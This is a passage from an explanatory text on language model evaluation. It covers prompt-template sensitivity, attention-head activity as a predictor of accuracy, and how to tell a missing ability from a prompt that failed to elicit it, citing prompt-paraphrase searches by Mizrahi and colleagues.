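Two templates can produce the same accuracy even when one is much closer to failing. Measuring the activity of the lexical task heads that Yang and colleagues identified might reveal the difference, since these heads tend to be more active on prompts that lead to correct answers. To find families of templates by mechanism rather than by appearance, an evaluator could also record the heads' activity on a small sample of questions, group templates with similar patterns, and check whether the groups differ in accuracy on other questions.

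The logit margin may provide some of the same predictions as head activity with less effort, because it requires only the scores of the rival answers. Measuring head activity is worth the extra effort only if it improves on predictions made from the margin alone.

Measuring a head's output also requires access to the model's weights, and commercial providers normally return only text and sometimes token probabilities. A company could run the test on its own models, but an outside evaluator would need special access.

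The evidence also comes mainly from simple tasks and one open model with 8 billion parameters. For some of those tasks, the heads account for little of the model's performance, so low activity in them might only mean the model represents the task elsewhere. For now, these measurements are more useful for investigating a surprising score than for adjusting it.

### A missing ability or a failure to elicit it

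A low score under one prompt can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the prompt did not elicit an ability it has. For example, when Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two words was longer, it scored 4% under one wording and 70% after they added quotation marks around the two words.

Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a model that simply lacked the ability should score near 50%, not 4%. Either the model chose the shorter word almost every time, or the scorer rejected the format of its replies. The 70% score is only modest evidence of ability, because it is 20 points above guessing and the researchers chose this example for its large difference in scores.

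An evaluator can search for a better prompt without testing every candidate on every question. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models. They tried all their paraphrases, roughly 175 per task, on 10 questions, then the best 100 on another 10, and then the best 10 on the remaining questions. With the prompts they found, text-davinci-002, an older model, scored above 90% on 8 of 10 tasks. If a model succeeds on questions that were not used in the search, it can do the task with that prompt. But if the prompt includes solved examples, the model may have learned the task from them, so its success does not show that it could do the task without them.

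Amplifying lexical task heads led the model to answer correctly on some prompts it had failed. These heads signal the task rather than the answer, so the model probably had the fact but failed to retrieve it, although this inference needs the controls discussed earlier.

Changing the prompt can also show that an earlier high score overstated an ability. Editing the documents showed that the small transformers had scored well by relying on a value's rarity instead of its recency. Searching for a prompt that restored the high score would have hidden the problem again.

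One prompt that works reliably on fresh and varied questions is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because another prompt might succeed even after a hundred have failed. An evaluator who concludes that a model lacks an ability should report how many prompts they tried and how they searched for them.
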